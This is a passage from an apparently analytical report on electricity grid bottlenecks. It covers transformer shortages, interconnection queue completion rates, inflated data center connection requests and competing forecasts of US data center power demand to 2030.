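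Some buyers can avoid the longest waits for transformers by ordering from abroad. Power Peak Digest reports that the Chinese manufacturer JSHP Transformer has delivered very large units to the United States in about a year, while some European and American factories quote three to six years. The shortage is therefore partly due to Western utilities being unwilling or not allowed to use some suppliers, and tariffs make it worse. *Data center surge is driving up transformer costs* (Behr, 2025) reports that imports were expected to supply 80% of the large high-voltage transformers installed in the United States in 2025.

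New transformer factories should help, but Rystad Energy's estimates of how much capacity they will add have varied. In May 2026, Rystad expected nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, close to gigawatts for this purpose) of new manufacturing capacity during the year. Four months later, its *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026) projected annual additions rising from 86 GVA in 2025 toward 160 GVA through 2028. Rystad had become less optimistic, unless it changed what it was counting.

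Yao and Dvorkin (2026), two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, give the gloomiest forecast. In *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion*, they modeled how much equipment the United States will need by 2030 for new projects and to replace aging units, and estimated how much copper, steel, nickel and other material would be available to make it. If electricity demand grows quickly, they expect the country to be about 28.5% short of what it needs, with copper running short first, from 2027.

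That figure covers a broad class of equipment, including solar inverters, electric vehicle chargers and the backup power systems inside data centers. Tuddenham reports that the shortage of transformers alone would be almost 15%, and that there would be none if demand grew modestly. Yao and Dvorkin also used materials as a stand-in for manufacturing capacity, because factories keep much of their production data private. Their model can help identify materials that could delay production, but it is weaker evidence of how long a buyer will wait in a particular year.

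Boucher and colleagues expect the US shortfall of step-up transformers to narrow instead, from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 in 2030. They attribute this partly to declining support for renewable power, which would mean fewer new plants needing transformers. For the next year or two, the market data from Rystad and McKinsey are the better guide, and they suggest that waits are still long but no longer growing much.

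### Workers and money

Grids also need people to plan routes, run studies, build lines and wind the copper coils inside transformers. About 8 million people build, maintain and operate grids worldwide, and the IEA estimates that another 1.5 million will be needed by 2030 under current policies, an increase of nearly a fifth. These jobs often take years to learn. Gramlich said the US industry "got out of practice" at building infrastructure during 25 years of little growth in demand.

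The IEA estimates that grid investment must rise from about $400 billion a year to around $600 billion by 2030. Later estimates suggest spending is already near that level. The IEA's 2026 investment report puts spending on electricity networks at about $550 billion in 2026, up nearly 20% in a year, according to Down To Earth. Rystad estimates that 2026 spending will be more than $650 billion, double the 2020 level.

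These totals may not be comparable. A rise of nearly 20% to $550 billion implies about $460 billion in 2025, well above the $400 billion the IEA gave in its electricity report. The difference could come from the year, the treatment of inflation or the types of equipment included, so the totals are not good evidence that the world has almost closed the gap.

Each dollar of grid spending also buys less than it used to. The IEA says prices for key grid components have nearly doubled over the past five years. Components are only part of a grid's cost, alongside labor and land, but if Rystad is right that spending has doubled since 2020, the amount of new grid being built has probably risen by much less.

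Utilities could shorten the wait by expanding the grid before developers apply, but in many countries they need a regulator's approval to recover the cost from customers' bills. If the expected data center or solar farm never arrives, those customers pay for a line that few people use. A regulator therefore has reason to ask for proof of demand first, and a long list of connection requests is poor proof because so many developers withdraw.

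## How much of the queue would ever be built?

El Español's word "blocks" fits queued projects that will open years late, or never, because the connection takes too long or costs too much, but not duplicate applications or projects that would fail on any grid. We can't tell these apart from the queue alone, but records of earlier applications show how many led to operating projects.

### What became of earlier applications

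The longest record of what became of applications to connect power plants and batteries is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's annual *Queued Up*, which covers the United States. The latest edition came out in July 2026. The American Public Power Association reports that, of the capacity developers applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, 13% was online by the end of 2025 and developers had withdrawn 75%. The other 12% had no outcome yet.

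The previous edition, by Rand, Manderlink, Zhang and colleagues (2025), breaks down results by technology for 19,510 requests made from 2000 to 2019, with a combined capacity of 3,144 GW. By the end of 2024, 19% of the requests had led to a working plant, but only 13% of the capacity had, so large projects were built less often than small ones.

| US requests from 2000 to 2019, by capacity | Operating | Still active | Withdrawn |
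|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 17% | 2% | 82% |
| Wind | 15% | 6% | 79% |
| Solar | 9% | 17% | 72% |
| Solar with batteries | 9% | 38% | 51% |
| Batteries | 5% | 30% | 63% |

The figures for solar and batteries are low partly because much of that capacity was still waiting. Excluding it raises the completion rate to 7% for batteries and 11% for solar, compared with 16% for wind and 17% for gas. Rates also varied by location, with 22% of the capacity requested in Texas operating, but only 9% in California and 8% in New York.

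Newer applications are also dropping out. *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW* (Wilson, 2026) reports more than 1,800 GW of withdrawals among projects that joined US queues in 2020 or later. In 2025 alone, by Interconnection.fyi's count, developers withdrew 733 GW, applied to connect 481 GW and brought 50 GW into operation. That is almost 15 GW withdrawn for each gigawatt that opened. This ratio understates a project's chance of being built, because plants that opened in 2025 had typically applied about five years earlier, while many of the withdrawals came from the much larger wave of applications that followed.

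The evidence for Europe is weaker. The United Kingdom's plan to remove 750 GW from its queue suggests that officials there also expect much of it never to be built. Spain's advanced-stage queue has shrunk, but partly because some projects were connected to the grid. Neither figure comes from tracking a group of applications to the end, so neither gives a completion rate comparable to the American 13%.

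### Why developers withdraw

Rand and colleagues list likely causes of withdrawal but don't measure how much each contributed. The causes, only some of which are grid problems, include high bills for grid upgrades, a shortage of transmission capacity, trouble with financing and permits, and new rules that require larger deposits.

The wave of withdrawals in late 2025 had at least one cause outside the grid. Interconnection.fyi's *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data (through EOY 2025)* attributes it partly to that year's tax law and partly to large groups of projects in the central United States reaching a deadline to commit or leave. S&P Global's *Five Key Takeaways from the 2026 US Interconnection Queues Analysis* (2026) also attributes renewables' falling share of US queues to the law, which brought forward the end of their tax credits. Standalone solar capacity in the queues dropped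 22% in a year. A developer will cancel a solar farm that loses money without the tax credit, even if the line next to the site has spare capacity.

For other projects, the queue itself is the problem. *An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue* (Johnston, Liu and Yang, 2026) covers 4,174 requests made between 2008 and 2020 to PJM, the largest US grid operator. The median connection cost was $50,000 per megawatt, but a tenth of projects faced $400,000 or more, about a quarter of what it costs to install a wind or solar farm. A 100 MW solar farm would pay $5 million at the median and at least $40 million in the most expensive tenth. Similar projects received very different bills, so developers often couldn't predict theirs.

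High connection costs made developers more likely to withdraw their projects. Those quoted more than $100,000 per megawatt in the second of PJM's three studies were 33% more likely than the rest to withdraw before the third. Expensive sites might also be worse in other ways, so Johnston and colleagues looked at changes in the quoted cost from one study to the next, which developers can't predict. They found a similar effect.

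Delays also hurt projects. PJM allowed six months for the third study, but the median wait was 15 months, and a tenth of projects waited three years or more. Each project that joined the queue slowed the studies of those behind it. Johnston and colleagues found that when one member of a group sharing upgrade costs withdrew, the others' costs didn't systematically rise. Withdrawals can set off a chain of rising bills, as in the valley example, but in PJM this seems to have been a smaller problem than the delays.

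They then modelled the queue and estimated that, if PJM had delivered its studies 50% faster, about 30% more capacity would have completed the process among projects that applied from 2012 to 2020, an extra 18.4 GW. This is good evidence that slow queues lose viable projects. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* reports that Berkeley Lab researchers had earlier warned that the backlog could itself lower completion rates.

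Even so, a 30% improvement on a completion rate of 13% gives only about 17%. The true loss is probably larger than the model shows, because faster studies wouldn't have made the upgrades cheaper. On the other hand, "completed" in the model means the developer signed a connection agreement, and many developers withdraw after that.

### How firm is an advanced-stage project?

The 13% rate covers every application, including those that developers abandoned within months. The IEA's 2,500 GW leaves out early-stage renewables, so a larger share of it should get built.

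US projects with signed connection agreements are a closer match for the IEA's late-stage group. In the regions where Rand and colleagues had dates, developers signed agreements for about 650 GW between 2000 and 2021. By the end of 2024, 42% of that capacity was operating and 43% had been withdrawn. If every remaining project opens, the completion rate will reach 57%. That is far better than 13%, but if a signed agreement is enough to make a project late-stage, the IEA's description of such projects as highly likely to be completed looks optimistic.

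In California, the typical solar project built since 2018 opened more than four years after its developer signed, largely because of trouble with buyers, permits or unfinished transmission lines.

As weak applications leave US queues, a larger share of what remains is at an advanced stage. At the end of 2025, 536 GW of the 2,061 GW still active had a signed or draft agreement, according to the American Public Power Association. That is 26%, up from 18% a year earlier. The remaining projects may therefore be completed at a higher rate than past projects were.

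### Nine times too many data centers

McKinsey's own research suggests that connection requests are a poor measure of demand. *Powering AI* found that the large loads waiting to connect in the United States were nine times the growth in data centers that McKinsey expects by 2030. Contracted projects and those likely to move forward within 12 months were alone twice that growth.

The forecast behind this comparison is about 84 GW of new IT load (the power drawn by the computers themselves), or about 120 GW of new power demand in total. McKinsey gives both figures but doesn't make clear which one it multiplied by nine. The first would give 756 GW and the second 1,080 GW.

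McKinsey considers most of the projects in the AI boom good-faith efforts, even those without a tenant. It expects the United States to run short of generating capacity by 2030, which could happen even if the queue is several times longer than what gets built.

### Why one data center can appear four times

Suppose a developer wants to build one 500 MW data center and would accept any of four sites, each served by a different utility. It doesn't know which utility can connect it first, so it applies to all four. If each asks for a refundable $1 million deposit, as ComEd does in Illinois, the developer ties up $4 million for a project that will cost billions. When one utility offers an acceptable connection date, the developer builds there and withdraws the other three requests.

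The four queues together contained 2 GW of requests, of which 0.5 GW was built. The completion rate is 25%, even though the developer was serious and the data center opened. Extra grid capacity would have got the data center built sooner, but the developer would still have built only one. Utilities have trouble spotting such duplicate requests, partly because data center developers often insist on confidentiality.

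Developers also have good reason to apply before they are ready. As The Next Web's *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests* explains, a company that waits for funding may end up behind a speculative request filed two years earlier. Power plant developers have the same incentive. In the period Johnston and colleagues studied, the first deposit for a typical 20 MW project in PJM was only $12,000, most of it refundable.

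Some applicants secure land and a grid connection in the hope of selling both to a company with the money to build a data center. *Fools Gold* (2025), an article by the US environmental group Sierra Club, cites 451 Research data on at least 50 developers that are planning large US data centers but have few or none in operation. They account for nearly a third of the planned capacity in that database. Their projects are less certain than those that already have a user, though a large cloud company may still buy a site and use it.

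Utilities know this, but they discount the requests by very different amounts. NV Energy, in Nevada, assumed that 15% of data center customers without firm contracts would connect, while PacifiCorp, which serves several western states, counted none of them. When the utility group Exelon asked for more collateral, its pipeline of likely data centers fell by 40%, to 11 GW. A new tariff in Ohio had an even larger effect.

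### Where the 700 GW figure comes from

Newspapers often put US data center requests at more than 700 GW. Аронова (2026) gave that total in *ИИ уперся в энергопотолок. Кто выиграет, кто проиграет*, a September article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, and said it was ten times what all US data centers use today.

The most likely primary source is the Sierra Club article, published in August 2025. The Sierra Club went through regulatory filings and investor presentations and found two dozen utilities that together claimed more than 700 GW of interest from data center developers. Four companies claimed almost half of that: Oncor in Texas with 156 GW, FirstEnergy with 80 GW, PPL with 56 GW and Southern Company with more than 50 GW, though Southern's figure included some other large customers. The total could also have come from McKinsey, since nine times 84 GW is 756 GW.

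The Sierra Club added up what utilities told regulators and investors about companies that had approached them. An approach can be much less than a formal application, and utilities have an interest in showing investors a long list of future customers. The Sierra Club has an interest in showing that the list is inflated, because it opposes the gas plants that utilities want to build for data centers. The commercial research firms agree that the list is inflated.

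| US estimate | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Interest reported by two dozen utilities, August 2025 (Sierra Club) | more than 700 GW |
| Data center requests, 2026 (Wood Mackenzie) | 1,066 GW |
| High-confidence large loads, early 2026 (Wood Mackenzie) | 303 GW |
| Forecast data center demand in 2033 (BloombergNEF) | 207 GW |
| Forecast data center demand in 2030 (BloombergNEF) | 118 GW |

The trade site Techstrong IT reports the 1,066 GW total and Wood Mackenzie's estimate that utilities and grid operators will commit to supplying about 28% of it. That is roughly 300 GW, close to the 303 GW of high-confidence commitments in Wood Mackenzie's *US data center pipeline* (2026). Hertz-Shargel's *US utility large-load pipelines* defines high-confidence load broadly, including not just sites under construction and customers that have made a financial commitment, but also projects in advanced talks that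 the utility is confident will go ahead.

Even this smaller figure is more than twice the demand that BloombergNEF, another research firm, expects in 2030 (Walton, 2026, *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW*). The comparison isn't exact, because the 303 GW includes factories and some of the projects will open after 2030. But it is consistent with McKinsey's finding that the most credible requests add up to about twice the likely demand.

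Texas may soon provide better evidence. Its grid operator, ERCOT, is tracking about 474 GW of large-load requests, around 90% of it for data centers. That is more than five times ERCOT's record demand. In August 2026 the governor ordered an audit, and ERCOT's report is due on 10 December. Meanwhile, the state has paused new connections for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more. According to the industry tracker DC Hub, 17 large loads needed only approval to switch on by late August. Together they would draw up to 6.6 GW, or 1.4% of the 474 GW. They are the clearest example of projects that are ready but can't connect, although the immediate obstacle is the audit.

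### Projects that are real but late

Rystad Energy went through announced data centers one by one and concluded that over half of the planned power capacity is unlikely to materialize by 2035. It attributes this to grid queues, equipment waits and permitting. Some of the missing capacity would exist if the grid were larger, and some may open after 2035, so Rystad's estimate doesn't measure the share of projects that are speculative.

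Kathryn Burke of the insurer Marsh told Osmonbekov that 50 to 60% of data center projects will miss the one-to-two-year schedule their developers hope for. Her forecast is easy to confuse with Rystad's, but it is only about delays. She said it was uncertain how many projects will eventually open.

Outsiders can also be too pessimistic about data centers that are close to opening. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks data centers with satellite images, replied that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than that. SemiAnalysis sells its own data, so it has a commercial reason to find fault with a rival's, but construction on this scale is easy to see in satellite images. However, the dispute concerns sites where construction has already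 begun, and most of the 1,066 GW is far from that stage.

### A discounted estimate

These rates allow a rough estimate of how much of the 2,500 GW developers might build. The low case uses US completion rates for batteries with a known outcome (7%) and for all applications (13%). It applies the 42% rate for signed agreements only to late-stage renewables, and Wood Mackenzie's 28% to large loads.

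The high case assumes that renewables under review and batteries are completed at the same rate as US projects with signed agreements. It gives late-stage projects an 80% chance of completion, because the IEA describes them as highly likely to be completed. It also assumes that half of the large loads go ahead, because McKinsey found that credible requests were twice the demand it expects.

| Part of the 2,500 GW | Capacity | Low case | High case |
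|---|---|---|---|
| Late-stage renewables | 600 GW | 42%, or 252 GW | 80%, or 480 GW |
| Renewables under review | 1,100 GW | 13%, or 143 GW | 42%, or 462 GW |
| Batteries | 600 GW | 7%, or 42 GW | 42%, or 252 GW |
| Data centers and other large loads | 200 GW | 28%, or 56 GW | 50%, or 100 GW |
| **Total** | **2,500 GW** | **493 GW** | **1,294 GW** |

So developers might build between a fifth and a half of the queue. A third, or a little over 800 GW, is a reasonable single guess, but it depends heavily on the completion rate for renewables under review. Each ten-percentage-point change in that rate changes the estimate by 110 GW.

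The low case assumes that the queues keep working as US queues have in the past. But calling power "blocked" implies a comparison with what would be built if the grid had room. If faster studies raised every rate in the low case by 30%, as in the PJM model, the total would be about 640 GW. A grid with plenty of spare capacity would allow more than that to be built, but duplicates and solar farms that lose money still wouldn't be.

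The estimate includes between 395 and 942 GW of renewable plants. They would generate about 540 to 1,290 TWh a year if they produced as much per gigawatt as the IEA's forecast implies, equal to 2 to 4% of the world's electricity in 2024.

US completion rates may not apply to the other 12 countries in the IEA's survey. Most of the US data comes from a period when applying was cheap and developers could file several requests to see which would cost the least. Countries that demand more money or a permit before accepting an application should have fewer weak projects in their queues. In India, where the IEA's figure comes from official plans rather than applications, the completion rate will depend mostly on whether the government carries out those plans.

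The rates could also be too high for some countries. Germany received requests for 400 GW of batteries in a single year, and if many of those reached the review stage, even 7% might be too high. Rates vary even within the United States. The share of requested capacity that reached operation was more than twice as high in Texas as in California, although the two states have the same federal tax system and many of the same developers.

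## Will data centers use 14% of US electricity by 2030?

Data centers might use 14% of US electricity in 2030, but 12 or 13% is a better guess. Two of the latest forecasts are for about 12%, and the published ranges run from 9% to 17%. It is fair for Alves to say that data centers "could" use 14%, but El Español overstates the claim by saying they "will".

### Where the 14% comes from

The figure comes from McKinsey's *Global Energy Perspective 2025*, a yearly outlook for the world's energy system published in October 2025. It concludes that data centers could account for more than 14% of US power demand by 2030 if current trends continue. The estimate is based on a pipeline of data center projects and allows for more efficient chips and buildings.

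The outlook has three scenarios, which differ in how fast the world moves to low-carbon energy. The 14% figure comes from the middle one, Continued Momentum. McKinsey uses this scenario for most of the charts because it lies between a slower and a faster path, not because it is more likely, and assigns no probabilities to the three. In Continued Momentum, bottlenecks ease and grids expand to meet rising demand. The newspapers therefore paired a warning that grids are falling behind with a forecast in which they mostly catch up. If the warning is right, data centers' share of US electricity in 2030 could well be lower than 14%, unless they generate their own power.

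McKinsey's chart shows data centers using 3% of US electricity in 2022, 14% in 2030, and 28% in both 2040 and 2050, though the analysts call growth after 2030 highly uncertain. At least one press summary of the outlook gave the year for the 14% figure as 2050.

The 14% covers every kind of data center, not just those for AI. In its latest forecast, *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory expects AI servers to use 55% of US data center electricity in 2030. Cooling and other overheads in the buildings that house those servers add about 14% to the servers' own use, which brings AI's share to a little over 60%. As a rough estimate, AI would therefore account for nearly 9 of the 14 percentage points.

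McKinsey doesn't seem to have updated the figure for its 2026 trends survey. Alves reports the same numbers, 3% in 2022 and 14% in 2030. McKinsey's slides for a 2026 US energy conference also use the 2025 outlook, with growth of 23% a year to 2030 and a "broad confidence range" around it.

In August 2025, McKinsey projected that data centers' share of US electricity would rise from 5.2% in 2025 to 11.7% in 2030, according to a chart reproduced by the law firm White & Case (2025). Two months later, McKinsey had raised its 2030 figure to 14%.

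McKinsey's 3% share for 2022 looks low. Berkeley Lab put the share at 4.4% in 2023, and it is unlikely to have risen by almost half in a year. McKinsey probably counted fewer data centers for 2022, which makes the growth since then look steeper.

### Do 90 GW and 14% fit together?

Checking the 14% against McKinsey's projection of more than 90 GW also requires the data centers' average utilization and total US electricity use.

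Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of US electricity, which implies a national total of about 4,100 TWh. Forecasts of the 2030 total differ widely. According to Axios' *Data centers dominate rising U.S. power demand growth* (2026), the IEA expects US demand to grow by 2% a year, which would bring it to about 4,600 TWh. But the IEA expected fewer data centers than McKinsey does, so a fairer low estimate of the total for testing the 14% figure is about 4,800 TWh.

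Smith and colleagues use a much higher total, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. Their percentages imply about 5,500 TWh, or growth of 5% a year.

| Average draw of 90 GW | Electricity per year | Share of 4,800 TWh | Share of 5,500 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 394 TWh | 8.2% | 7.2% |
| 80% | 631 TWh | 13.1% | 11.5% |
| 90% | 710 TWh | 14.8% | 12.9% |
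| 100% | 788 TWh | 16.4% | 14.3% |

If data centers average 80% of their full draw of 90 GW, as assumed earlier, they would use less than 14% of US electricity with either total. To reach 14%, they would have to average 85% of full draw with the low total and 98% with the high one.

Older McKinsey figures suggest how the firm reached 14%. Briefs' *AI Data Centers Are On Track To Use 12% Of All U.S* (2026), a news item on a 2024 McKinsey study, gives 606 TWh in 2030, or 12% of the country's electricity. That implies a national total of around 5,100 TWh. Voronoi's *Data Centers Are Devouring U.S. Power* (2025) also gives a 12% share and puts data center capacity at more than 80 GW. If both describe the same forecast, McKinsey assumed that data centers run at about 86% of capacity on average. Applying 86% to 95 GW, which is consistent with "more than 90", gives 716 TWh, or 14% of the national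 total.

So the two projections are consistent if 90 GW is close to what data centers actually draw, but not if it is the size of their grid connections. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers use only about half of their connection capacity on average, because operators want backup equipment and room for maintenance. At that rate, data centers with 90 GW of connections would use 7 to 8% of US electricity.

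The Portuguese report's comparison with California is also wrong. California uses roughly 280 TWh a year, an average of 32 GW. At 80% of full draw, 90 GW of data centers would use more than twice that, so Alves's word "comparable" is a large understatement. McKinsey's original wording, that 90 GW exceeds the state's entire power demand, is true even in the busiest hours. Demand on the grid that serves about 80% of California peaked at 52 GW in September 2022, a record at the time.

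### McKinsey's other projection, 121 GW

*Powering AI*, McKinsey's article on the risk of overbuilding, projects that US data centers will reach 121 GW in 2030, a third more than the 90 GW McKinsey projection reported in newspapers. Both projections came out in 2026.

A difference in definitions doesn't explain why the newer projection is higher, and could mean the gap is even larger. The 121 GW is IT load, which excludes cooling and other overheads. McKinsey equates 84 GW of new IT load with about 120 GW of new power demand, or about 1.43 GW of supply per gigawatt of computing. At that ratio, 121 GW of IT load would need 173 GW. The newer projection is therefore almost twice as high as the older one if the 90 GW already includes cooling and other overheads, and a third higher if the 90 GW is also IT load.

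About two-thirds of the gap between the older projection of 90 GW and the newer one of 121 GW comes from a higher starting point, and the rest comes from faster growth. The newer projection includes 84 GW of growth, so it starts from 37 GW of IT load, compared with about 30 GW in 2025 in the older one. It then grows by 27% a year, while the older one grows by about 25% a year to go from 30 to 90 GW in five years.

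This doesn't necessarily make the 14% out of date. *Powering AI* gives no share of US electricity for its 121 GW, and that share depends almost entirely on how close to full power the equipment runs on average. If 173 GW of data centers averaged 80% of full power, they would use about 1,200 TWh, or 22% of even the higher national total. At 50%, they would use 758 TWh, or 14% of that total.

The lower result seems more plausible. Smith and colleagues expect that in 2030 overheads will add 36% to the electricity used by computing equipment in US data centers, and only about 14% at AI sites. McKinsey's 43% is higher than both, so its 173 GW may include a margin above what the data centers would normally draw.

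McKinsey calls the path to 2030 "relatively certain in all scenarios" because companies have announced their projects, secured connections and published their spending plans, but other forecasters are much less sure.

### What other forecasters expect

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research for the power industry. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) projects that data centers will use 9% to 17% of US electricity by 2030, up from 4% to 5% today.

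BloombergNEF expects data centers to use 12% of US electricity in 2030 and 20% in 2035, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026). S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* gives 728 TWh for 2030 but no percentage. The table adds shares for S&P Global and the IEA, calculated from the range of national totals above.

| Forecaster and date | Year | Scope | Method | Result |
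|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab, December 2024 | 2028 | excludes cryptocurrency mining | shipments | 6.7–12% |
| IEA, early 2025 | 2030 | all data centers | mainly shipments | about 430 TWh, or 8–9% |
| McKinsey, October 2025 | 2030 | all data centers | project pipeline | more than 14% |
| EPRI, February 2026 | 2030 | all data centers | project pipeline | 9–17% |
| S&P Global, 2026 report | 2030 | probably includes cryptocurrency mining | not stated | 728 TWh, or 13–15% |
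| Smith and colleagues, June 2026 | 2030 | excludes cryptocurrency mining | shipments | 649 TWh, or 11.8% (range 9.5–15.3%) |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | 2030 | all data centers | mainly planned facilities | 12% |
| BloombergNEF, July 2026 | 2035 | all data centers | mainly planned facilities | 20%, from 194 GW |

McKinsey's 14% is above the central estimates from Berkeley Lab and BloombergNEF, but inside both of the ranges that forecasters have published for 2030.

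Some of the disagreement is over how much electricity the whole country will use. If the national total were 4,800 TWh instead of 5,500, Smith and colleagues' 649 TWh for data centers would be 13.5% of US electricity, not 11.8%, which would close most of the gap with McKinsey's figure. Their total looks high. Energy Central reports that EPRI expects total US demand to grow by 2 to 3.6% a year to 2030, well below the 5% that NERC's forecast implies. NERC compiles its forecast from those of grid planners, so the inflated connection requests described earlier may have raised it.

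The same problem affects estimates of data centers' share of growth in US electricity demand. Smith and colleagues calculate 33% for 2024 to 2030, using NERC's total. The IEA's figure to 2030 is about 50%, and McKinsey's for the next decade is about 75%. A forecaster who expects little growth from factories, heating and electric cars will attribute a large share of total growth to data centers, even with a modest forecast for data centers.

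### Counting chips

Forecasters have two main ways to estimate how much electricity data centers will use. They can count the computers that manufacturers expect to sell, or the buildings that developers plan to put them in.

Smith and colleagues estimate data centers' electricity use by counting computers. They begin with market research firms' figures on sales of servers and of accelerators, the specialized chips that do most AI work. Just over 7 million accelerators shipped in 2024, and 19 million are forecast to ship in 2030. The researchers assume that an AI server lasts five years and use this to calculate how many are running in any given year. They multiply that number by the average power of a server, then add storage and networking equipment, cooling, and electrical losses.

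Average power is the hardest part. A server draws much less when idle than when working, and servers that answer users' questions spend much of the day waiting, because companies need enough of them for the busiest hours. The model combines the two states:

average power = (working power × utilization) + (idle power × (1 − utilization))

Suppose a server is rated at 10 kilowatts, draws 8 when working and 2 when idle, and works 20% of the time. Its average draw is 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2, or 3.2 kilowatts. If it instead works 30% of the time and draws 3 kilowatts when idle, the same hardware averages 4.5 kilowatts, about 40% more.

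The real values are uncertain by about this much. Smith and colleagues had assumed 40% utilization for these servers in 2024, but industry experts told them this was too high. They cut it to levels that reach 20% in 2030. Measurements support an idle draw of 20% of rated power, but some experts suggested it could reach 50% in commercial AI data centers. Raising both idle draw and utilization to 30% increases the forecast for 2030 from 649 to 782 TWh, the largest effect of any single change the researchers tested. Cutting chip shipments by 15% instead lowers the forecast to 578 TWh, and shortening the life of AI servers to four years lowers it to 590 TWh.

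Shipment forecasts also have weaknesses. Chip buyers order six months to two years ahead, so forecasts beyond that are largely guesswork. Analysts often estimate the number of chips by dividing expected revenue by an expected price, and both can change quickly. Recent forecasts of how many accelerators will ship in 2030 are as much as half the earlier ones, while revenue forecasts have risen, because manufacturers are selling fewer but more powerful chips. Smith and colleagues also had to assume that all custom chips designed by companies such as Google and Amazon go to the United States, although Google runs some of its chips in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

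For a question about grids, the most important limitation is that their model leaves out changes in power availability. It counts a chip as running even if the chip is sitting in a warehouse because its data center has no grid connection. If grid delays become common, the model's estimate will be too high.

### Counting projects

EPRI's researchers instead built low, medium and high scenarios from state-level data on data centers that are operating, under construction or announced. McKinsey's analysts also used a pipeline of projects to arrive at the 14% figure.

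This method shows where the demand will be, unlike a national sales figure. S&P Global (2026) expects data centers in Virginia to draw 16.6 GW from utilities in 2026, up 27.7% in a year, and those in Texas 13.5 GW, up 35.9%.

A forecast can overestimate demand by counting too many announced projects, and developers often announce the full size of a campus that they will fill over many years. It can also overestimate how much electricity that capacity will use. BloombergNEF's 194 GW for 2035 would use about 1,700 TWh at full draw. For this to be 20% of US electricity, the country would have to use 8,500 TWh, about twice as much as today. BloombergNEF must therefore expect the data centers to average well below full draw, so 1,700 TWh is far more than the firm intended.

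For distant years, the error can go the other way. Few developers announce in 2026 what they will open in 2035, so a forecaster who relies on announcements will tend to raise the figure as new ones appear. BloombergNEF's recent forecasts fit this pattern. James (2026), in *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*, reports that the firm's December 2025 forecast of 106 GW for 2035 was 36% above its April 2025 forecast. The July 2026 forecast was another 83% higher, so the figure for 2035 rose from about 78 GW to 194 GW in 15 months.

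BloombergNEF has also published a forecast based on chips, which reaches 207 GW in 2033. That is more than its July forecast projected for 2035, so even a single firm's estimates depend heavily on the method.

### How much do data centers use now?

Forecasters also disagree about data centers' current share of US electricity. Nobody meters the whole industry, so the share has to be estimated, and estimates for 2025 differ by more than half.

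- Smith and colleagues estimate growth of 22% from 2024 to 2025, which gives about 234 TWh, or 5.6% of US electricity. Part of this is a projection, because their shipment data stopped in the third quarter of 2025.
- The Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly review of world energy, puts it at nearly 313 TWh, according to Canary Media. That is about 7.5%.
- S&P Global's forecast for 2025 was 366 TWh, or almost 9%, probably including cryptocurrency mining.

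Two published figures fall between these. BloombergNEF's was 5.9% in July 2026. The Deep Dive's *US Data Centers Now Consume 7% of Total National Power Demand* gives 7%, which it attributes to the IEA.

How fast data centers' electricity use must grow to reach 14% depends on the estimate for 2025. They would need 672 to 770 TWh in 2030, depending on the national total. Starting from Smith and colleagues' estimate of 234 TWh in 2025, that requires growth of 23 to 27% a year for five years. Starting from the Energy Institute's 313 TWh, 17 to 20% a year is enough. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers' use grew by 14% from 2023 to 2024 and 22% the next year, and they project 29% for 2026. Growth would therefore have to stay close to its recent pace for the rest of the decade if their 2025 estimate is right, but could slow a little if the Energy Institute's is.

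### How have earlier forecasts done?

It is too early to judge any forecast for 2030, but a few shorter-term ones have had time to succeed or fail.

Berkeley Lab's December 2024 report slightly overestimated data centers' electricity use in 2024. Smith and colleagues' newer estimate for that year, 192 TWh, is at the bottom of the report's range, mainly because manufacturers had shipped fewer AI chips than earlier data showed and because the researchers lowered their assumptions about how heavily servers are used. But their new central estimate for 2028, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the old range.

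S&P Global, by contrast, underestimated demand. It forecast 58 GW of US data center demand for 2025 and later put the actual figure at 64.4 GW, 11% higher. The IEA's projection may also have been too low. It projected that data centers would use about 6% of US electricity in 2026, according to The Deep Dive, and its estimate of their share has already reached 7%.

Forecasts for later years have risen much more than these misses would justify. S&P Global raised its 2030 forecast from 117 GW in June 2025 to 183 GW in May 2026, including cooling and cryptocurrency mining. The table's 728 TWh probably corresponds to the older forecast, because S&P's electricity forecasts are about 71% of what 117 GW and 58 GW would each use at full draw all year. At the same rate, 183 GW would use about 1,140 TWh in 2030, or more than 20% of US electricity.

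*Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* (Marshall, 2026) reports that EPRI's estimates are about 60% higher than they were two years earlier.

Repeated upward revisions to the forecasts don't necessarily mean that 14% is too low. Analysts have raised their forecasts largely because companies have announced more and bigger projects, and only a small part of that construction has had time to finish. Forecasts for 2025 were off by around a tenth, while those for 2030 have risen by half or more. Much of that increase could disappear if power, chips or money run short.

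### Worldwide

Data centers use a much smaller share of the world's electricity than of US electricity. Kim, Farchi Behar and colleagues (2026), of Columbia Business School, estimate that they will use nearly 1,000 TWh by 2030, about 3% of global demand. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports on the IEA's November 2026 outlook, which also covers 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 GW. TechSpot puts worldwide data center use at up to 1,935 TWh in 2035, roughly what India uses today.

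The global forecasts have held up well so far. McKinsey projected that demand would grow 17% a year from 2022 to 2030. According to Canary Media, it rose 59% between 2022 and 2025, or nearly 17% a year. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 17% for 2025, in line with the agency's projections.

Data centers' share of electricity demand is high in the US because the industry is concentrated there and other US demand has grown slowly. Axios reports that the IEA expects world electricity demand to rise by 3.6% a year to 2030, driven by factories, air conditioning and electric vehicles as well as data centers. In McKinsey's outlook to 2050, North America is the only region where data centers add more to electricity demand than any other sector.

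## Is AI causing the grid shortage, and does the shortage slow AI?

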